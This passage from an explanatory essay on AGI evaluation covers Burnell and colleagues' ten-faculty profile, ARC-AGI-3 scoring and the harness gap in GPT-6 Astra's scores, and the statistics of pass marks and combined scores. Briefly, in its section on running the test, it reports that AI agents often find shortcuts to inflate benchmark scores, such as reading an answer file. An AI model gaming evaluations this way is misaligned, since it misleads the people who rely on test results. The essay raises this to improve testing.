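The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that need several of the basic ones at once. Burnell and colleagues break each faculty down further. Memory, for example, includes remembering to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk when you get to the shop, and forgetting outdated information.

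The test has three stages. First, the testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability, so that a failure points to a particular weakness. The tasks should be private and vary in format and in how hard people find them. Some should be easy for people, since machines often fail such tasks. An independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results.

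Next, the testers give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. The sample should be representative of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This is a more modest comparison than the AGI score's "well-educated adult", and it would be based on measurement instead of an assumption about what such an adult can do.

Finally, the testers work out what percentage of the people the system beat on each of the ten faculties. These percentages make up its profile, which might show that the system did better than 97% of people at reasoning and 20% at learning. Burnell and colleagues also want testers to report how uncertain each figure is, because tasks can be badly written or measure the wrong thing, and because a system can give very different results when it repeats the same task.

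The nearest thing to a pass is a profile above the human median on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues say such a system would match the abilities of at least half of the people in the sample. That is true of each faculty taken separately, but far fewer than half of the people would have such a profile themselves. If people's scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, then:

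share of people above the median on all ten = 1 / (10 + 1) ≈ 9%

If abilities were uncorrelated, about one person in a thousand would reach the median on every faculty. So a system that just clears the median on every faculty has a more even set of abilities than most adults. It would be unfair to say that a system lacks general intelligence because it falls slightly below the median on one or two faculties. Burnell and colleagues say more cautiously that such a system is likely to struggle in some real situations.

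They also describe a system that reaches the 99th percentile on every faculty, which would match almost anyone in the sample at almost anything. They would still want further checks before drawing conclusions, since no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

Unlike Hendrycks and his co-authors, Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because they care about what a system can do, not how it does it. Developers also often don't reveal how their systems work, and it may be impossible to separate the model from the rest. Burnell and colleagues admit that, oddly, a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Tools can also spoil a test. If a system looks up a historical date online, the question tests its ability to search rather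 than its memory. Burnell and colleagues would settle such cases test by test, but insist that people should at least get the same tools.

They deliberately leave speed out of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware, although they think testers should record it everywhere. In the AGI score, speed is worth 10 points. They also chose not to make creativity a separate faculty, because judging whether a new idea is good is so subjective. Nor would a profile describe what a system tends to do when left to itself, such as how readily it takes risks, which is another deliberate omission.

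The main weakness is that much of this test doesn't exist yet. The three profiles in the paper are of imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition in particular, and that many of the good tests in other areas are public, so developers may have trained their models on them. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and executive functions, with results due on 1 June 2026. Even a full set of tests would still need the human sample.

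No one has also shown that the ten faculties are the right ones, and Burnell and colleagues call them a hypothesis. A system that can't plan will probably do badly at long projects, but they say researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to practical work.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 covers much less but is much further along. It comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that François Chollet co-founded to run his ARC-AGI tests. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an AGI could learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The first two ARC-AGI tests used still puzzles made of coloured squares. ARC-AGI-3 uses short turn-based games and measures how quickly a player learns them.

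Players get no instructions and aren't told the goal. They have to work out the rules by trying things, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has several levels and requires only very basic knowledge of the world and no particular language.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. A system's score depends on how many actions it needed compared with people:

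score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

Suppose a person finishes a level in 20 actions. A system that also takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. Squaring the ratio of human actions to system actions penalises systems that try everything until something works. Taking fewer actions than the person earns nothing extra. Later levels carry more weight because they require a better understanding of the game.

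Only actions that change something in the game count, so a system can compute for any length of time between moves without affecting its score. The score therefore measures how much experience a system needs to learn, not how much time or computing power it uses.

The comparison group was about 500 untrained members of the public, and at least some of them solved each game. At launch, the human figure for each game came from the second-best of ten first-time players. By September, ARC Prize described it as the median among players who completed a level, which is easier to match. Both versions exclude people who gave up, so the comparison is with people who succeeded, not the average person who tried.

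At launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The models must have failed to finish most of the levels, because taking too many actions would not by itself produce scores that low. ARC Prize planned to stop a system after five times the human number of actions, and a system that finished a level just within that limit would get 4% for it.

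Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and in July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model can keep notes to itself from one turn to the next but loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. In the Provider Adapter harness, the model keeps its private reasoning between moves, and software condenses the record when it gets too long so the model can keep using its earlier work. OpenAI designed these features for its own models.

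Playing under the Standard harness is a bit like playing chess by post with severe amnesia. You can read your notes, but if you didn't write down why you moved the bishop, you have to work it out again, whereas with the adapter you remember the reason.

Astra can also spend more or less effort on reasoning before it acts, and ARC Prize tried six settings with each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
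|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did far better with the adapter and its reasoning set to "none" than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The 99.9% run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run with the Standard harness, probably because a model that retains its conclusions doesn't have to work them out again.

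In the Standard column, the no-reasoning setting scored much higher than the low-reasoning setting. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result, but perhaps a model that can't reason in private puts more of its thinking into the notes, which are kept.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level in the official tests. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning retained and its history condensed. Its overall score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

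In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With the extra features, the score rose from 38.3% to 99.9%, though OpenAI ran the earlier test itself. Either way, Astra was a very large advance on a model released the same year. Many people instead compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness, which makes Astra look nearly thirteen times as good. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake.

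The adapter contains no information about the games, so it would be wrong to treat 62.7% as the real score and 99.9% as a trick. Chollet allows general settings that any customer can use, but not software built for this benchmark. There is good reason to exclude such software, because a high score can come mostly from the intelligence of the people who built it. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had designed a harness by hand, and 0% with the same approach on an unfamiliar game.

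The adapter also makes for a fairer comparison in one respect, because the people who played the games could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, which the model cannot do under the Standard harness. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and it needs a common harness to compare different companies' models. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both the adapter and the Standard harness.

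The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with a rival model under the same conditions, and the 99.9% score is the relevant one for judging whether any system can learn these games as efficiently as people do. Burnell and colleagues would presumably prefer the 99.9%, since they want to test whole systems, though Hendrycks and colleagues might call the condensed record another contortion.

Other companies' results show the same gap. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released in November, scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%.

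### Why ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI

A full score on ARC-AGI-3 means that a system finished every level using no more actions than the human comparison figure. Astra did better than that on most levels. In the adapter, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

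Astra's play also suggests that it was learning the rules rather than finding solutions by chance. For each game, it invented a shorthand, a little like algebra, to record where the objects were, what each control did, and which changes to make in which order.

ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so this isn't a new standard. Its reason is that the games are small and tidy. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, every game has a definite goal, and nothing outside the game matters. Learning to run a shop or comfort a friend isn't like that. ARC Prize's definition requires an AGI to be able to acquire any skill a human can, and the games test only one type of skill.

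A result from ARC Prize's public competition supports this caution. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. This figure isn't directly comparable with Astra's 62.7%, because contest entries face different conditions from commercial models. But the system was built to win this contest, and it scored this highly without anyone claiming that it is generally intelligent.

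In ARC Prize's *Results*, Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 96.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, only two points behind the best models. It scored 81.7% on the second version and 2.55% on the third. The first two versions use still puzzles and the third uses games, but the same people designed all three to measure the ability to learn. A better harness might have helped the model on the games, but its puzzle scores clearly didn't predict how it would do on them.

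Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The games used for the official score are hidden, but the format and 25 other games were public before Opus 5 was developed. ARC Prize attributed the model's 30.2% score to better logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives a reason for doubt, reporting that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than the older Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

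Ning thinks this pattern fits a model that has trained on games of this type, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Opus 5 could also be better at reasoning and have had relevant practice. The same question arises for every model since, including Astra, and an ARC-AGI-3 score alone isn't enough to answer it. Running the newer models on private games from several unconnected designers would help.

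### Comparing the three measures

Legg and Hutter listed properties that a good test of machine intelligence would have and used them to rate eleven older proposals, including the Turing test. The list is also useful for comparing the three newer measures, although some of these ratings are debatable.

| Property | AGI score | DeepMind framework | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid: measures intelligence itself | Broad, but no human results | Broad, but untried | One kind of learning |
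| Informative: more than pass or fail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wide range: from very low to superhuman | Up to human level | Up to the best people tested | Up to human level |
| General: suits any kind of agent | No | No | Partly |
| Dynamic: tests learning over time | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Unbiased: favours no culture or species | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Fundamental: doesn't need updating | Partly | Partly | No |
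| Objective: needs no human judges | No | Depends on the tasks | Yes |
| Fully defined | Partly | No | Yes |
| Practical: quick and automatic | No | No | Automatic, but expensive |

ARC-AGI-3 is easy to trust as a test because its rules are fixed, a computer keeps the score, and the player has to learn something in every game. But this design limits how much it covers. The AGI score and the DeepMind framework cover far more of what people mean by general intelligence, but the AGI score depends on graders' opinions and the DeepMind framework depends on tests that researchers have yet to write.

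ARC-AGI-3 has the least lasting value of the three measures. The best adapter score reached 99.9% in about six months, and Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas. The other two measures may stay useful longer, because testers can replace the tasks and keep the list of abilities.

Not every property on the list matters equally for AGI. Legg and Hutter wanted a test that could be used on anything from a fly to a learning algorithm and that didn't favour humans. But a test of whether a machine's abilities are as broad as a person's has to compare it with people, and it doesn't need to work on flies. The list also doesn't cover whether a system would get the same score twice, whether its developer could have trained on the questions, or what software it may use, all of which now seem essential.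 Astra's two scores show how much the choice of software can matter.

Legg and Hutter had a proposal of their own, called universal intelligence, which turns their definition of intelligence into a formula. An agent interacts with an environment, which could be a game or anything else a computer can simulate, and receives rewards for doing well. Its intelligence is its expected total reward in every possible environment, with simpler environments counting for more:

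intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in it, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment that needs a program 10 bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. This weighting favors agents that try simple explanations first, which Legg and Hutter regard as part of being intelligent.

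This measure has no ceiling at human level and no cultural bias, and it would never need updating. But it can't be calculated, because no program can work out K(μ) for every environment. A practical version would have to test agents in a large sample of simulated environments and use a workable substitute for K. ARC-AGI-3 is the closest of the three to that idea, since it scores how well an agent does in unfamiliar environments. However, its games were designed to be solvable by people, and there are only 135 of them.

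## What a threshold test must specify

None of these measures is yet a complete threshold test. ARC-AGI-3 has no pass mark for general intelligence, the AGI score has a pass mark but no human results to support it, and DeepMind's framework still lacks many of its tests.

Testers would have to settle ten things in advance for a threshold test to be complete: the definition of AGI, the range of tasks, how new the tasks are, learning, long tasks, the human comparison group, the tools, repeated runs, who runs the test, and the pass mark. Leaving any of these open allows a particular kind of mistake.

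### The claim and the tasks

Testers should first state which definition of AGI they are using. Otherwise people can accept the same result and draw opposite conclusions from it. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the claim "this system is AGI" is undefined, rather than false, until someone specifies a family of tasks, how often each kind of task comes up, how to score performance, and a budget of time and other resources.

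A threshold test must specify how often each kind of task comes up, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a system completes 95% of office tasks but only 40% of household planning tasks. It succeeds about 90% of the time if nine in ten tasks are office tasks, but less than 70% of the time if the two kinds are equally common.

Once testers have defined the range, they should draw tasks from it at random, or they may test whatever was easiest to collect. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 12% used only material their creators already had on hand, and another 27% used some such material. Only 17% included any randomly chosen tasks.

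Test questions chosen for convenience can mislead in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

Testers also need to know that a failure came from lacking the ability they meant to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required answers in a particular format, which is itself difficult for some models. A model might solve the problem but lose the point for a missing bracket. Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting separately and allowing retries.

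The tasks must be new, or testers may mistake memory or heavy practice for general ability. *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) points out that a developer with unlimited data and computing power can train a system to do well at a known task. It proposes giving more credit for tasks that differ more from the system's training examples.

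That would be a good solution if testers could see the training data, but developers of leading models rarely publish it. Testers therefore have to write new tasks and keep them secret. Some tasks should have rules invented for the test, such as an unfamiliar card game or a small made-up language, because a system can't have practised those exact rules.

### Learning and long tasks

A system that learns nothing new could pass many tests with what it already knows. To prevent this, testers could teach it an invented filing system on Monday, correct its mistakes on Tuesday, and give it new files to sort the following week. They shouldn't let the developer retrain the system between these sessions, but it may use any memory of its own.

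Burnell and colleagues distinguish a failure to learn from a failure to remember. Testers can usually tell them apart by checking the system immediately after the lesson and again a week later. A system that sorts the files correctly only the first time has probably forgotten the rules, while one that is wrong both times probably never learned them.

Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to make existing knowledge almost useless. The system receives a stream of ten-digit binary signals with no assigned meaning and has to predict the next one. This isolates learning well, but predicting meaningless signals is very different from learning an office job, so a broad test would need other kinds of learning too.

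The test needs to cover long tasks separately because a system that succeeds on short ones may fail on long ones, as METR's time horizons show. Suppose a job has 100 steps, a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The system completes the job only about 37% of the time. If it notices and corrects half of its mistakes, its success rate rises to about 61%. A long task therefore also tests whether a system can check its own work.

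Testers should score long tasks separately. If only five tasks in a hundred are long, a system can fail all five and still score 95%.

Some tasks should also have no solution. Science News noted in early 2025 that researchers mostly gave AI models separate problems with known answers, whereas people often don't know whether a problem is solvable and have to decide when to give up. If a timetabling task is impossible, a system should get the point for explaining why and lose it for submitting a false timetable after three days of work.

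### The people and the tools

Testers have to choose whether to compare the system with typical adults, experts or the best person available. If they choose typical adults, supporters shouldn't later describe a pass as beating experts.

If the best person's score is the pass mark, testers who recruit more people will tend to raise it unintentionally, because the best of 1,000 people will usually do better than the best of 100. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile instead, partly because it is difficult to say how uncertain a maximum is.

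Even the median needs a fairly large sample. With 200 people, the sample's middle score could fall anywhere from about the 43rd to the 57th percentile of the population. Only about a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included any comparison with people.

Testers also shouldn't set a standard that hardly any of those people could meet, such as the median in all ten domains. On one set of assumptions, only about 9% of adults are above the median in every domain, while about 60% are above the 10th percentile in every domain. A test of whether a system is as broadly able as a typical adult could therefore require the 10th percentile in every domain and a higher percentile on average.

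People and systems should have the same tools, and testers should settle on one harness before the test, so that nobody can choose afterwards between two scores like Astra's. Testers also need to limit spending, because a developer could otherwise pay for a higher score by having the system try many more possible answers. According to Science News, OpenAI's o3 cost about $30 per ARC-AGI puzzle in an efficient mode and could cost about $3,000 in another.

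### Running the test

Someone other than the developer should run the test. Science News reported that o3 solved more than a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But OpenAI had funded the set and had access to the problems while developing o3. The result may have been valid, but outsiders had no good way to check.

An independent organisation should therefore keep the tasks, run the system, and have experts mark the answers without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them. It should also read the system's logs, because a system that finds the answer file on the test computer may get every answer right without solving the tasks. Lassiter and Bent note that AI agents often find shortcuts that raise their benchmark scores, and that testers seldom detect or penalise them.

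Repeating some tasks shows how much a system's results vary by chance, but it can't replace testing many different tasks. Suppose testers give a system 20 tasks five times each, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. By the design-effect formula, those 100 runs give about as much information as one run on each of 33 different tasks.

### The arithmetic of a pass mark

Testers have to publish a pass mark before they see any results. Otherwise, a score of 84% will look like a pass to people who expected 80% and a failure to people who expected 90%. Testers also have to decide how sure they want to be that the system has reached the mark. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16% of benchmarks came with an estimate of uncertainty or a statistical test.

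Suppose the system must succeed at least 90% of the time, and the testers want 95% confidence. That means a system with a true success rate below 90% should have no more than a 5% chance of passing. The simplest test allows no failures. A system that succeeds 90% of the time gets n tasks right in a row with probability 0.9^n, so the testers need:

0.9^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 28.4

The system therefore has to complete 29 tasks in a row. Engineers test parts with the same method. A guide from the standards organisation ASTM (2021) uses a required reliability, a confidence level and a number of permitted failures. According to Accendo Reliability, an engineering website, the test that needs the fewest samples is always one that permits no failures.

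But good systems will often fail this short test. A system that succeeds 98% of the time is well above the threshold, yet its chance of completing 29 tasks in a row is only 0.98^29, or about 56%. If the test has ten domains and the system must pass all of them, its chance falls to 0.56^10, or about 0.3%. A person who fails one task in 50 would have the same chance.

The solution is a longer test that permits some failures. If a system's true success rate is p, its chance of passing a test of n tasks with at most c failures is:

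Σ (n choose k) × (1 − p)^k × p^(n − k), for k from 0 to c

For each number of permitted failures, testers can find the shortest test that a system with p = 0.9 would pass at most 5% of the time.

| Failures permitted | Tasks per domain | 98% system passes one domain | 98% system passes all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 56% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 61 | 88% | 27% |
| 5 | 103 | 98% | 84% |
| 10 | 167 | 99.9% | 99% |

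With 103 tasks per domain and up to five failures allowed, a system that succeeds 90% of the time fails about ten on average, so it rarely passes. A system that succeeds 98% of the time fails about two and nearly always passes. This requires 1,030 tasks over ten domains instead of 290.

*CORE-RL* (2026) gives similar figures for programs that learn to control a simulated robot. To show with 90% confidence that such a program fails no more than 5% of the time, a tester needs 45 runs without a failure, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three. The number of runs needed also grows quickly as the program's failure rate approaches the limit.

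Testing a system close to the threshold therefore takes many more tasks. A system that really succeeds 92% of the time is above the 90% threshold, but it passes the 103-task test only about 16% of the time. Giving it an 80% chance of passing would take about 1,300 tasks in each domain. So a narrow miss doesn't show that a system is below 90%, and testers should say only that they haven't shown it reaches 90%.

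Requiring a pass in every domain doesn't make a mistaken pass more likely, because a system that is too weak in even one domain has at most a 5% chance of passing in that domain. Retakes do. A system that succeeds exactly 90% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the 29-task test, but if it takes the test ten times, with new tasks each time, its chance of passing at least once is about 38%. A developer could get the same advantage by entering ten slightly different versions of one model. Testers therefore need to limit the number of entries and publish all the results.

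### Combining the domains

A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth has an average of 90% and a minimum of 0%. Whether it passes may depend on which number the testers use.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, connects the common rules with one formula. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀:

combined score = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here p controls how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more. As p falls further, it approaches the lowest score.

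| Scores in ten domains | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in all ten | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% in nine, 50% in one | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |
| 100% in nine, 0% in one | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5's ten AGI scores | 57% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, but 30% for storing memories | 60% | 54% | 49% | 30% |

A single score of 50% barely changes the geometric and harmonic means, but a single zero reduces both to zero. If GPT-5 could store even a few memories, its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 54%, while its average would rise by only three points. Such jumps make these means awkward for tracking progress.

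To avoid the collapse, Fourati replaces zero with a very small number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. But a different small number would give a different result. Fourati's preferred score averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this score, GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%, based on an earlier version of the AGI scores in which GPT-5's total was 58%.

Fourati considers a score of 24% more realistic than one of 58%, partly because a version of GPT-5 scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence because scores on two unrelated tests can be close by coincidence.

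The choice of rule should follow from the definition of AGI:

- **The minimum** suits Hassabis's definition, which requires all human cognitive abilities.
- **A count of domains passed**, such as eight out of ten, suits definitions that require "most" cognitive tasks.
- **An average** suits Nilsson's measure, the percentage of jobs a machine can do. For OpenAI's definition, testers could weight each type of work by its economic value.
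- **A geometric or harmonic mean** suits the view that abilities depend on one another, so that a very weak memory limits what good reasoning can achieve.
- **A minimum standard in each domain plus an average** suits a comparison with typical adults, who have weaknesses but seldom lack a whole ability.

Šprogar sets an even stricter rule than a minimum score. A system must meet all twelve proposed requirements at once, because a specialised program could meet any one of them and only the combination is hard. For the AGI score, this rule doesn't change which systems pass, because an average can reach 100% only if every domain does.

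Averages also require weights. Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten abilities equally but accept that other choices could be reasonable. If storing memories counted for 20% instead of 10%, and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 51%. It would rise to about 63% if storing memories didn't count. Dividing an ability into several domains also changes its weight. Memory makes up 30% of the total because Hendrycks and colleagues split it into three domains.

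No set of weights will satisfy everyone, so testers should publish the score for each domain as well as the verdict. Readers who prefer another definition can then apply their own rule.

### Objections to any threshold

Some people doubt that any test of this kind could work, because a general system should be able to handle an unlimited variety of tasks and a test can include only a limited number. Majumdar argues that no computer procedure could identify every AGI without ever making a mistake.

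But a threshold test doesn't need to be infallible. People find driving tests useful even though examiners see only a tiny fraction of the situations a driver will meet. As in Shieber's dartboard example, a random sample can support a conclusion about a very large range of tasks. The verdict should always state that range, because the sample can't support conclusions about tasks outside it.

Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI. Replacing 1% of the tasks can lower the success rate by at most one percentage point, which matters only for systems close to the pass mark. But slightly rewording every task could lower it much more, as the altered surgeon riddle suggests, so testers should include altered versions of familiar problems.

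Another objection is that developers will aim at any well-known test. Šprogar's tests are public, so somebody could build a system just to pass them. Šprogar concludes that a failure is informative, but a pass is informative only if the developers didn't know the tests, and no such pass has been reported yet.

Testers can reduce the problem by publishing the rules, keeping the tasks secret, and replacing them after each use. Computers can help produce new tasks. Legg and Hutter describe a proposal by Smith in which an algorithm keeps generating problems and the system being tested earns points for its answers. Testers would also need to add new types of task occasionally. If a developer responded by building a system that was good at unfamiliar tasks in all ten domains, the test would have encouraged roughly the ability it was meant to measure.

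A human standard may also be a poor fit for machines. People's abilities vary with culture and education, so Majumdar considers "human-level" a social comparison rather than a definition. Burnell and colleagues expect AI systems to develop abilities that their list of human faculties doesn't cover.

Testers could use a standard that doesn't depend on people. Legg and Hutter describe the C-Test, a set of sequence puzzles by Hernández-Orallo that uses a mathematical measure of complexity to set each puzzle's difficulty. It gave sensible results when people took it. But it covers only a few types of puzzle, and it wouldn't show whether a machine's abilities are as broad as a person's. Testers can make a comparison with people fairer by not requiring the machine to have every human sense, and by separately reporting any abilities it has that people lack.

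The last objection is that a sharp threshold misdescribes a gradual change. Nothing important happens when a system's success rate rises from 89% to 91%. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that he didn't think it mattered whether models were generally intelligent, and that he cared more about what people could use them for.

This is largely right as a description of the technology, but people sometimes need a yes or a no, such as when a contract or a law depends on whether AGI exists, or when a company announces that it has built one. Schools set pass marks for exams even though pupils just above and just below the mark know about the same amount. Both thresholds are conventions, and they do little harm if the full results are public.

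### A sample protocol

The protocol below uses the ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues. The numbers are only examples.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Claim | This version of the system has mental abilities about as broad as those of a typical adult with a secondary education |
| Range | Ten faculties, with 100 tasks for each |
| Sampling | A random draw from 1,000 tasks per faculty, with quotas for subject, format and difficulty |
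| New tasks | Secret tasks by writers with no ties to AI developers, including invented games and altered versions of familiar problems |
| Learning | A lesson, a check the same day and another a week later, with no retraining by the developer |
| Long tasks | All problem-solving tasks take people between four hours and a week |
| People | 300 adults per faculty, with the same instructions, tools and time limits as the system |
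| Tools | One harness and one spending limit; web search on for problem solving and off for memory |
| Runs | Each task counts once; testers repeat ten tasks per faculty ten times to measure variation |
| Administration | An independent organisation runs the test, marks the answers and reads the logs |
| Entries | Two per developer each year, with all results public |
| Pass mark | For every faculty, 95% confidence that the system beats the person at the 10th percentile; an average of at least the 50th percentile over all ten |
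| Report | Pass, fail or undecided, with all ten percentiles and their margins of error |

Suppose the person at the 10th percentile completes 70% of the memory tasks. By the same calculation, the system's pass mark is 78 out of 100. If the mark is the same for every faculty, a system with a true success rate of 85% in each has about a 98% chance of reaching any one mark and about an 80% chance of reaching all ten. On the earlier assumptions about how abilities correlate, a little under half of adults would meet both parts of the standard.

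The long tasks would cost the most. If 300 people each did three tasks, and a task took two days on average, they would need 1,800 working days. Three tasks are also too few to measure one person well. Burnell and colleagues suggest item-response theory, a statistical method that accounts for how hard each task is and would help testers combine results from people who did different tasks. The percentiles for problem solving would still be less precise than the others.

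Naming the half-remembered actor could be one of the 100 memory tasks, because Burnell and colleagues count knowledge of society and culture as part of memory. The testers would prepare the description as in the fairer version of the celebrity test. They would give it to both the system and the adults in the comparison group, and neither could use web search. A correct name would add one point to the system's memory score out of 100.

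The testers could use a description of an actor who doesn't exist as one of the 100 metacognition tasks, since the right answer depends on the system recognising that it doesn't know of anyone who fits.
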